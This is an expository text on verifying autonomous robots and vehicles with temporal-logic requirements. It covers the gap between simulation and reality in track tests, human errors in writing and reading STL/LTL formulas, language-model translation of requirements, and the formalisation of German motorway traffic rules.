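A simulated run, whether it passes or fails, is evidence about the simulator. In the closed-loop equation, x(t+1) = f( x(t), π(x(t)) ), a simulator replaces the physics f with a program that imitates it. The controller π can be the same software that will run on the machine, but in the simulator it reacts to simulated observations. The loop can magnify small differences between the simulator and the real world, so the real robot may take a different route from the simulated one.

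For the delivery robot, the simulator and the machine can differ in four main ways:

- In their dynamics: real wheels slip on a polished floor, and motors weaken as the battery drains.
- In what the sensors pick up: a simulated camera image may lack the glare from a window, and a simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one.
- In timing: the robot's own computer may be slower than the tester's, so that decisions come later.
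- In how others behave: a simulated porter follows a script, while a real one may stop to let the robot pass.

### A simulated pedestrian and a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car to find out how often the simulated results recurred (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu that detects obstacles with neural networks. They tested it at GoMentum Station, a test site in California whose roads they had scanned with lidar and cameras to build a detailed copy for the simulator.

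In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, pauses partway and walks on. The team described it in Scenic, a programming language that lets testers leave quantities random within stated limits. They randomised the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement, written in metric temporal logic, was that the centre of the car always stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian.

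VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain machine learning, drew values from the Scenic program, ran the simulator and computed the robustness of each run. Of 1,294 runs, 2% violated the requirement. VerifAI can also search for failures, but here it sampled at random, so 2% is an estimate of how often the simulated car fails when the three quantities are uniformly distributed.

Track tests took far more work. Eight people needed about four hours to set up the scenario, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. The team therefore chose seven cases: two that failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three that passed but lay close to failing cases (M1 to M3), and two that passed and were surrounded by other passing cases (S1 and S2). On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The table gives the robustness of each run in metres, which is the smallest distance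 minus 2.5.

| Case | Robustness in simulation | Robustness on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 | 0 of 2 |

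Five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of test cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs (93.3%) of cases that had passed in simulation were safe. Fremont and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of test cases, but they are shares of runs. Both cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe in at least two track runs, and four of the five that had passed were safe in every run.

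The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If its verdicts were unrelated to those on the track, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.9%, assuming the runs were independent. The shares of unsafe runs are much less certain. At 95% confidence, five unsafe runs out of eight are compatible with a true share between 24% and 91%, and one out of 15 with a failure rate of up to 28%.

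The shares also don't apply to other systems. Edviken and Lundström (2021), in *Safety assurance of autonomous vehicles using temporal logic in scenario-based simulations*, mention the 93.3% among the promising results that led them to use Scenic and VerifAI on a trajectory planner from the company Zenseact. They used a different simulator, tested a different controller and ran no track tests, so the figure doesn't show how often their simulated passes would also be passes on a track.

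### Why the track runs differed

Part of the difference came from the test equipment. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. The dummy was meant to walk at 1 m/s, so starting it half a second late would put it half a metre from its intended position. GPS errors could also shift the car's starting point. The team also listed other possible causes: incomplete physics in the simulator, differences between simulated and real sensor data, and the different computer that ran Apollo in the car.

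To remove the effect of starting the platform by hand, the team extracted the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. The five repetitions also differed from one another. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

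Fremont and colleagues measured these differences with the Skorokhod metric, which allows for shifts in time and takes the largest deviation in time or space. Two runs have a distance of 1 if they are identical except that one starts a second later, or except that they are 1 m apart at a single moment. The real runs differed from their simulations by 5 to 11 on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4.

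Replaying the six unsafe runs also pointed to faults in Apollo. In four, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first, and in another it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

### From a difference to a required margin

As in the Segway experiment, a limit on the simulator's error determines how much margin a simulated pass needs. If the real delivery robot always stays within a distance ε of the simulated robot's position at the same moment, a pass in simulation guarantees a pass in reality only if the simulated run's robustness is at least ε.

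The clean run from the first section passes by 0.1 m. If positions can differ by 0.15 m, that is not enough, because the real robustness could be as low as 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 m. The simulated robot came within 0.6 m of an obstacle, so the real one might come within 0.45 m. To allow for this, the tester can tighten the limits on d, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and g, the distance to the goal, and evaluate this formula in the simulator:

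*always(0..30) (d ≥ 0.65) and eventually(0..30) (g ≤ 0.05).*

If a simulated run satisfies this formula, the real run satisfies the original formula. The clean run ends 0.05 m from the goal, so it barely meets the arrival condition, but it fails the clearance condition.

Simulated failures need the same caution. The close pass has a robustness of −0.1 m, so the real robot might well meet the requirement. The short stop, at −0.8 m, would be a failure on the real robot too. If obstacles move, errors in their positions also add to the margin the tester needs. If the real porter may be 0.2 m from the simulated porter's position, the margin is 0.35 m.

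Case M3 had a simulated robustness of 3.35 m, the second highest of the seven cases, but in one run on the track the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy and the robustness fell to −0.56 m. The simulated margin would have had to be 3.91 m to cover that run, and none of the seven cases had one that large. Fremont and colleagues likewise conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

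A tester can find ε only by comparing simulations with the real machine. If 299 real runs in randomly drawn situations all stay within 0.15 m of their simulations, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such runs do. But if those 299 real runs also meet the requirement, they are evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even without a simulator. The comparison saves work mainly when the tester can reuse it for other requirements or controllers.

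### Bounds measured on hardware

The Caltech group behind the Segway experiment later measured this kind of difference on a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1 (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*). They commanded the robot to walk at speeds from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.3 m/s forwards. It was required not to exceed the commanded speed by more than a set amount during the first half-second, and then to stay within a set tolerance of that speed for the next second.

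They compared robustness directly, so they didn't need to convert a difference in position into a margin. They ran two searches using Bayesian optimisation with a guaranteed tolerance. The first was for the commanded speed with the lowest average robustness in the simulator, and the second was for the speed at which the simulator and the real robot differed most in robustness.

The lowest robustness in simulation was 0.014, a narrow pass. The largest difference between simulated and laboratory robustness was 0.105, so the real robot's average robustness could be as low as 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. In the worst laboratory run, walking forwards at full speed, the robustness was −0.0454 because the robot failed to hold its speed, probably because the battery was losing charge.

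The difference also depended on the ground. It was largest on a ramp outside the building, at 0.127, and intermediate on grass and sand. A tester who measured it only in the laboratory would have underestimated the margin needed outdoors.

Akella and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their theorem led them to expect the failure. A difference of 0.105 can be in either direction, so a real robustness of about +0.12 would have been equally compatible with the measurements. The bound also applies to the average over repeated runs at one commanded speed, so individual runs can fall below it. Like the grid of tests in the section on finite testing, it assumes a limit on how irregularly the robustness varies, in this case with the commanded speed.

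The difference between a whole simulated run and a whole real run depends on the controller, so a new controller requires new measurements. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, avoided this by measuring the error over a single time step. They sent random commands to wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. After each step, they compared the robot's position and heading with a simple model's prediction. From 600 comparisons, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of such errors are no larger than 0.198.

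They then added random errors of up to this size to every step of the model, and tried at least ten sets of controllers before choosing one. In the simulator, the chosen set had at least a 99% chance of reaching a goal among obstacles, with 95% confidence. On the real robots, it succeeded in all 40 randomised runs. A controller developed in the same way for a quadruped succeeded in all ten of its runs.

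However, the bound covers only one step, a thirtieth of a second, while a simulated run could last 200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 200 will. Errors can also accumulate, because a robot with one weak motor pulls to the same side at every step, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. The 40 successes are encouraging, but on their own they suggest only that the failure rate is below about 7%.

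Some work on the gap between simulation and reality involves no real machine. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) bound the difference between a model made of a few equations and a more detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality. Even for a wheeled robot described only by its two position coordinates, collecting the data and computing the bound took about a day and a half.

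Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) show in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* that such a bound can fail even within simulation. An earlier method assumed that the detailed simulator was deterministic. When they ran a controller designed with that method 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random noise, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their new bound allows for noise, but it limits only the error in the average next state. A guarantee for a physical robot would still require measuring the difference between the simulator and the robot and adding it to the bound.

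### What the log leaves out

Testing the real machine removes the simulator's errors but introduces measurement errors. One of these arises because the distance changes between samples, and it is larger when obstacles move as well as the robot. Suppose the delivery robot, moving at 1 m/s, passes a porter walking the other way at 1.5 m/s. They are closest, at 0.49 m, midway between two samples taken 0.1 s apart. At both samples the distance is 0.506 m, so the run passes, although the robot came 1 cm closer than the 0.5 m limit.

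If the tester knows only the two speeds and not the paths, the true minimum could be up to 0.125 m below the logged one, which is more than the margin of the clean run. Sampling 50 times a second reduces this possible difference to 0.025 m. The tester should subtract both that amount and the position sensor's error from the logged margin.

The choice of what to measure also matters. The requirement in the track experiment used the distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. The same distance can therefore mean a collision in front of the car and a metre of free space beside it. The smallest distance was 2.06 m in the run with the collision, but 1.58 m in another run where the car did not hit the dummy.

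Fremont and colleagues also obtained accurate GPS trajectories for only four of the 23 runs. One of the five unsafe runs of F1 and F2 violated the requirement by 6 cm. If a measurement error caused the apparent violation, the share of simulated failures that recurred drops from 62.5% to 50%.

Missing obstacles can distort the robustness more than imprecise distances do. Suppose d comes from the delivery robot's own camera, and the camera misses a trolley. The log then gives the distance to the nearest object the camera did detect, perhaps a wall three metres away, and the robustness rises as the robot drives into the trolley. On the track, if the team had relied on Apollo's own list of obstacles, the dummy would have been missing from the log for at least a second in the run that ended in a collision.

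One response is to write requirements for the detections themselves. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) to do this. Ordinary STL works with a fixed list of signals, which is awkward for a camera because the number of objects in view changes. STPL combines a temporal logic for detected objects with a logic of spatial regions, so a formula can compare the areas that objects occupy at different times.

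For the delivery robot, a tester might require that whenever the camera detects a person well inside the image, it also detects a person in an overlapping area in each of the next five frames. A detector that stops detecting a porter for a few frames would violate this rule. The tester could check the rule without hand-labelled images.

The rule checks only whether the detections are consistent. If the camera never picks up the porter, the run passes vacuously. To catch this, the tester needs an independent record, such as data from a second sensor or hand-labelled images. Monitoring STPL formulas can also take a lot of computation, and *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* describes balancing expressive power against computability as the main challenge in designing such a logic.

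### A standard for simulators

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published the first internationally agreed way for developers and regulators to judge whether a simulator is good enough for testing automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026). The document, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue more quickly than a full International Standard.

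The scheme assesses how well a simulation environment performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. It has to cover use because a simulator can be accurate enough to test one requirement but not another.

Manufacturers can use the scheme to support an application for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's own requirements. Qualifying a simulator doesn't show that any particular controller is safe. The scheme may also need further work to cover newer kinds of simulation. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops automated driving and contributed to the document, told Highways News that the company hoped to see it extended to "the latest advances in simulation methods". He did not name any, but simulators that generate camera images with neural networks are an obvious candidate.

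## Does the formula say what its authors meant?

Suppose the delivery robot reaches its goal after 12 seconds, then backs into the doorway of the ward and stops there. The robot is 0.6 m wide and the doorway 1.6 m. Standing in the middle, the robot has exactly 0.5 m free on each side, the smallest distance the requirement permits. A porter is waiting to push a bed through. As long as he keeps half a metre away from the robot, the run satisfies

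*always(0..30) (d ≥ 0.5) and eventually(0..30) (g ≤ 0.2),*

although nobody can get a bed into the ward. The robustness of this run is zero, right on the borderline. In a doorway 10 cm wider it would be 0.05 m, and the bed still wouldn't fit.

More testing against the same formula doesn't reveal the problem. A falsifier would not report this run, because its robustness isn't negative, and 299 random runs that all ended in the doorway would count as 299 passes. Those passes would be good evidence that the robot satisfies the formula, but not that it is useful to the hospital.

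The tester could add a condition on w, the width of the largest gap left in the doorway. But *always (w ≥ 1.2)* would forbid the robot from ever going through, because the gap is at most 1 m while the robot is in the doorway. The more lenient *always(0..25) eventually(0..5) (w ≥ 1.2)* requires only that the gap be wide enough at some moment in every five seconds, so a robot that pulls out for an instant every few seconds satisfies it. The tester can rule this out by requiring the gap to last, but each fix covers only behaviour that somebody has already thought of.

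The width w also stands in for a requirement that LTL and STL cannot state directly. The hospital wants a bed to be able to get through at any time, whether or not one comes. Sogokon and colleagues point out that LTL cannot express that something is always possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because its formulas refer to all the ways a system could continue, but a recorded run shows only one of them.

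Errors in requirements may matter more than errors in software. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

### Can people see what a formula permits?

The obvious precaution is for a person to read the formula before testing and check that everything it permits is acceptable. Many researchers recommend temporal logic partly because they think people can do this. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested that belief with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups.

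The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. For each case, a participant saw a map and an STL formula that restricted blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- The formula is valid, because blue wins on every run that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no run can satisfy it.
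- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

The last answer corresponds to the blocked doorway. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60.

On average, participants got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the formulas in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have got about 15 right.

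The participants also tended to approve formulas. More often than not, they judged valid formulas correctly and misjudged formulas that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning run and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, this bias is worse than the opposite one because it lets through formulas that permit harmful behaviour.

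Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, with a correlation of 0.28 with the score. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Thirteen people is a small group, but the result is a reason not to accept an expert's confidence as evidence that a formula is right.

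Siu and colleagues also varied the format, showing some cases as a raw formula, some as indented English with one condition per line, and some as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors. The length and nesting of the formula had no significant effect either, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex formulas. An experiment of this size could have missed modest effects of format or complexity.

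The belief that formulas are easy to interpret had little support in the literature. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable. Three cited relevant research on human understanding but did not use it in their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Siu and colleagues decline to extend their 45% figure to the validation of real robots, for several reasons. All the participants were new to the task, even the experts, who seldom check formulas by hand in their own work. Someone who works with a real system would have some idea of how often its specifications are wrong. Participants were paid for correct answers, whereas a mistake in practice could lose someone their job or injure someone. On the other hand, the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues consider them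 simple compared with what most mobile robots need.

### Does it help to draw example runs?

Hurley and colleagues then tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases as either valid or invalid. The game was similar, and blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

A control group answered without drawing runs. Participants in the other two groups had to draw three winning runs that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any run that violated the formula. The analysis excluded eight people who had given up and four who took part in a separate think-aloud trial.

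| Group | Mean accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The groups were small, and the five-point advantage of drawing with feedback is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −6 to +16 points. So the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Even with 16 extra points, though, people would misjudge more than a fifth of the formulas. (The overall mean of 65% is not an improvement on the earlier 45%, because the earlier participants had three answers to choose from.)

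The drawings help explain the errors. On invalid formulas, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than the others to have drawn runs that satisfied the formula. They had probably found three winning runs, as the rules required, and not looked hard enough for a losing one. One participant looked for a losing run instead: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged."

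That participant was in effect falsifying the formula by hand. Hurley and colleagues recommend training people to look for such cases, and they wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants might do better than logicians. Their participants worked on an artificial game in a single session, so the effect of longer training is still unknown.

### Writing formulas is harder than reading them

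The capture-the-flag experiments gave people finished formulas, but someone also has to write them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study of LTL errors reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk about robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the 2022 study, students and researchers described short formulas in English and wrote formulas for English sentences. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave similar tasks to other groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024). The table combines the results, with the 2022 study in the first three rows. Because the questions varied, differences between rows are less meaningful than differences within a row.

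| Group (number of people) | Wrong descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 (57) | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |
| Students of autonomous agents, 2023 (22) | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 (18) | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a temporal-logic symposium (24) | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL (31) | 48% | 66% |
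| The same course, after the lecture (24) | 39% | 63% |

Every group made more mistakes in writing than in reading. In the 2022 study, the most common mistake in writing was to leave out an *always*. For the delivery robot, a tester might write

*if called then eventually(0..30) arrived*

for the rule that the robot must come within 30 seconds whenever a porter calls. Without *always* in front, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If nobody calls at that moment, the run passes vacuously, even if the robot ignores every later call.

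Another mistake is to assume that *eventually* refers to the first time a condition holds, when it can refer to any time the condition holds. Suppose the robot must open its parcel hatch exactly once, and the tester writes "eventually, the hatch is open and from the next state on it is always closed". This permits the robot to open the hatch ten times, as long as it stays closed after the tenth. A correct version is "the hatch is closed until it is open and from the next state on always closed". In the 2022 study, experienced researchers made this mistake in four formulas, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

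Many students also misread *until*. Half of the 2021 group and nine of the 11 students in 2022 described at least one formula as if its second part never had to happen. A student who reads *until* this way would think that *clear until arrived* accepts a robot that keeps clear of obstacles forever and never arrives.

Even *Little Tricky Logic* contains a mistake of this kind. It calls the formula *(always red) until (not red)* unsatisfiable, but any run in which the light is off at the start satisfies it. The second part is then true immediately, so *until* requires nothing of the first.

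A formula can also change meaning on a recording, because recordings end. In standard LTL, "always, in the next state, red" means that the red light is on in every state after the first. Under the usual rule that a next state must exist, the same formula is false on every finite recording, because the last state has no successor. Mistakes about the length of a run were common in the 2024 study.

These surveys used abstract questions about lights and locomotives, and the participants had no tools to check their meaning. Greenman and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better in practice. They also warn that a tool may not expose a mistake, because it finds no counterexample when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

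*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online course companion that the same research group built from its list of typical mistakes. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, such as a missing *always*, so a wrong choice suggests what the learner has misunderstood. The tutor then asks more questions of that type. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. These figures show what learners get wrong, but not whether the practice makes them better at writing requirements for a real system.

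### Structured sentences and ready-made patterns

Engineers can also avoid writing temporal logic themselves. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements in a restricted form of English, with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. An engineer might write "whenever a porter calls, the robot shall within 30 seconds satisfy *arrived*", and the tool generates the formula. It adds the outer *always* automatically, which removes the most common error in the surveys.

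NASA researchers tried FRET on ten challenge problems from Lockheed Martin, which are models of control components with requirements in ordinary prose. Their case study is good evidence that specialists can express realistic aerospace requirements in FRET's restricted language, but much weaker evidence that other people can, because the team included people who had developed the tool. A structured sentence can also contain the wrong condition. An engineer could write the delivery robot's two conditions correctly in FRET, and the robot could still block the doorway.

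Pattern catalogues work similarly. Greenman and colleagues report that Dwyer and co-workers sorted specifications from industry and research into a taxonomy of recurring forms. Menghi and co-workers did the same for robot missions, using hundreds of natural-language specifications. A typical pattern is response, *always (if P then eventually Q)*, where the writer only has to fill in P and Q.

Patterns can also help writers notice choices they might overlook. Suppose the delivery robot must visit the pharmacy and the ward. The formula *eventually at the pharmacy and eventually at the ward* allows the visits in either order, so a robot could satisfy it by going to the ward first, without the medicine. A catalogue that lists ordered visits separately prompts the writer to ask whether the order matters. Greenman and colleagues think that a ready-made operator for strictly ordered visits could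 prevent some mistakes with *eventually*. This is plausible, but their surveys looked for errors and did not compare writers with and without a catalogue.

### Formulas learned from recorded runs

If people find it hard to write formulas but easy to recognise good behaviour, a program could perhaps learn the formula from examples, an approach called specification mining. The tester labels recorded runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and the program searches for a formula that is true of every acceptable run and false of every unacceptable one. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys such methods for LTL. Some use existing constraint solvers, some enumerate formulas in a carefully chosen order, and others use deep learning.

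Usually many formulas fit the same examples, and programs often prefer the shortest. The four invented runs from the first section show how this can go wrong. Suppose the tester labels the clean run acceptable and the close pass, the short stop and the late crash unacceptable. The intended formula, with its conditions on clearance and arrival, separates them correctly. But at 20 seconds, the robot's distance from its goal is 1.2 m on the clean run and 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 m on the others. A program could therefore return the much shorter formula

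*always(20..20) (g ≥ 1.1),*

which requires the robot to be at least 1.1 m from its goal after 20 seconds. It agrees with every label and has nothing to do with what the tester wants.

More examples would eliminate this formula, but mining still depends on what the examples contain. If none of the recorded robots stopped in a doorway, the program cannot learn from them that stopping there is unacceptable.

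Somebody therefore has to check the learned formula, which raises the same difficulties that Siu and colleagues found. They quote a formula that an earlier research group had learned from data and presented as interpretable. If z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, the formula requires v_y to be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise, it requires y to fall below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. Translating the formula into English is easy, but a reader would have to know a good deal about the system to judge whether the rule is sensible.

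### Translation by language models

Several recent projects use a language model to translate the requirement from ordinary prose, and they differ mainly in how they guard against mistakes. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines compact language models with symbolic reasoning, and *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses automata to guide the translation. Symbolic methods can reject a formula that is ungrammatical or that cannot be true on any run, but they cannot choose between two well-formed formulas with different meanings, such as the joined formula and the *until* formula for the delivery robot.

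Benchmarks such as *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) measure translation accuracy. Researchers usually judge a translation against a reference formula. Comparing the text of the two formulas is too strict, since *always clear* and *not eventually not clear* are written differently but mean the same thing. For LTL, a program can instead check whether the formulas are equivalent by searching for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. If no such run exists, the translation counts as correct.

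This standard is exact, but meeting it only shows agreement with whoever wrote the reference. In the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, researchers got 28% and 34% of their formulas wrong. People who build a benchmark have more time and better tools, so their error rate is presumably much lower, but a model can still be marked wrong for a correct formula or right for repeating a human mistake. Matching the reference formula also doesn't guarantee that *clear* refers to the right signal with the right threshold.

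*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers whether models return an equivalent formula each time they receive the same requirement. Formulas that differ in meaning are a useful warning, because at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a formula is right, since a model may repeat the same mistake every time, such as leaving out an *always*.

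The same study explores ways for people without training in logic to judge a translation. The model has to explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and another tool can draw the formula as a timeline. The experiment by Siu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the explanations help, because English text did not make their participants more accurate. They did not test timelines. A model's explanation may also describe the requirement correctly even though the formula means something else.

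Another safeguard is to let the translator decline to answer. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) combines a check on meaning with selective conformal prediction. As with conformal prediction for robustness, any guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration. For example, calibrating a translator on short commands for household robots gives no assurance that it will translate a hospital's safety rules correctly.

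All these methods assume that the prose has one correct translation. "Reach the goal and avoid obstacles" does not, because it leaves open whether a collision after arrival counts, so even a perfect translator would have to guess. *ClarifySTL* (2026) takes the more promising approach of clarifying the requirement with the user while translating it into STL. This works for ambiguities that the system detects, but a clear requirement that omits doorways has no ambiguity to detect.

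### Asking about runs instead of formulas

People are much better at judging one run than at judging everything a formula permits. In the 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues, the symposium researchers were wrong on 8% of questions that asked whether a given run satisfied a formula and 34% of questions that asked them to write a formula. Several tools therefore show runs next to formulas.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one of them, STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at example runs that the tool generates, notices where they differ from the intended behavior, and revises the formula. The tool's users in that project, who had a background in logic, reported that it helped even them. This is encouraging, but it is their own experience, not a controlled comparison.

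The choice of examples matters because Hurley and colleagues' participants could draw winning runs for bad formulas. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a variety of runs that only just satisfy the formula, because these might include cases where the formula and the intention differ. Such a search could well find the robot in the 1.6 m doorway, where the robustness is zero. But it would also produce many harmless runs in which the robot passes a shelf at 0.5 m, and would probably miss a robot that blocks a much wider passage with plenty of clearance on both sides.

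*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a method intended for checking the output of language models. The model generates several candidate formulas, and the program adds variants that contain typical human mistakes. The program then finds a run that satisfies one candidate and violates another, and shows it to a person, who decides whether the run should be acceptable. These decisions eliminate candidates until one is left. If none is left, the program reports a problem.

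The delivery robot's late crash is such a run, because it satisfies the *until* formula and violates the joined one. A hospital manager who knows no temporal logic can say whether a robot that delivers its parcel and then hits a shelf has done its job.

In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such judgments for sets of three to nine candidates. The candidates were participants' answers from the earlier surveys, so the study did not test how PICK handles the mistakes of language models. The effort seems modest for a requirement that may govern thousands of test runs. But the method can only choose among the formulas it has. Both the joined formula and the *until* formula accept the robot in the doorway, so a user comparing them would never be asked to judge that behavior.

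## How have formal requirements been used to test road vehicles?

People who test cars can start from traffic law, whereas a hospital has to invent most of the requirements for its delivery robot. Traffic law uses words such as "congestion" that a court can interpret after the event, but somebody has to define them before a program can evaluate them.

### Turning traffic law into formulas

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, who include Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, translated rules for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They worked in four steps:

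1. Collect the relevant passages from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions.
2. Restate each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it.
3. Define the conditions the rule refers to, such as "in the same lane", in terms of recorded positions and speeds.
4. Combine the conditions into a formula in metric temporal logic.

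The third step settles questions that the law leaves open. For example, a car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are going no faster than 10 km/h. At 11 km/h, the same three vehicles count as "slow-moving traffic", a separate condition.

### The safe-distance rule

Section 4(1) of the German regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer and colleagues drop "as a rule" and require a distance that prevents a collision with any vehicle ahead in the lane, even if one or several of them stop suddenly. They calculate this distance as

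d_safe = v²/(2b) − w²/(2c) + v·t.

Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car ahead. The follower can brake at up to b and the car ahead at up to c, and t is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the follower's braking distance, the second is the distance the car ahead covers while it brakes, and the third is how far the follower travels before its brakes come on. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds.

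Suppose the follower is driving at 35 m/s (126 km/h) and the car ahead at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Then

d_safe = 61.3 − 29.8 + 10.5 = 42.0 m,

so a gap of 45 m satisfies the rule and a gap of 40 m violates it.

A driver can't prevent someone else from pulling into the gap. The rule therefore allows three seconds, counted from the start of the other car's cut-in, to restore the safe distance. To express this, the formula needs an operator that looks backwards. *Once(0..3) φ* holds if φ was true at some moment in the last three seconds. The complete rule is

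*always (if (the other car is ahead in the same lane and not once(0..3) (it began to cut in)) then gap > d_safe),*

and a monitor evaluates it for every other vehicle within sensor range.

Suppose the slower car cuts in 25 m ahead. The gap is much less than 42 m, but the exception applies. If the follower brakes evenly to 25 m/s over the three seconds, the gap shrinks to 10 m. The safe distance when both cars travel at 25 m/s is 9.0 m, so the follower meets the requirement. If the slower car had cut in 20 m ahead, the same braking would have left 5 m, and the follower would have violated the requirement.

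### Most human drivers fail

Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their rules on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, nearly all from a data set of drone footage from German motorways. Although each recording lasts only several seconds, just 62.9% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 77.9% obeyed the speed rule, and 36.6% obeyed all the rules tested. The failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3%, barely more than the 63.4% of vehicles that broke at least one, so few vehicles broke more than one.

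The safe-distance rule was lenient by human standards. If both cars are driving at 126 km/h, it requires a gap of only 13.4 m, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and very hard braking. German driving schools teach learners to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 63 m.

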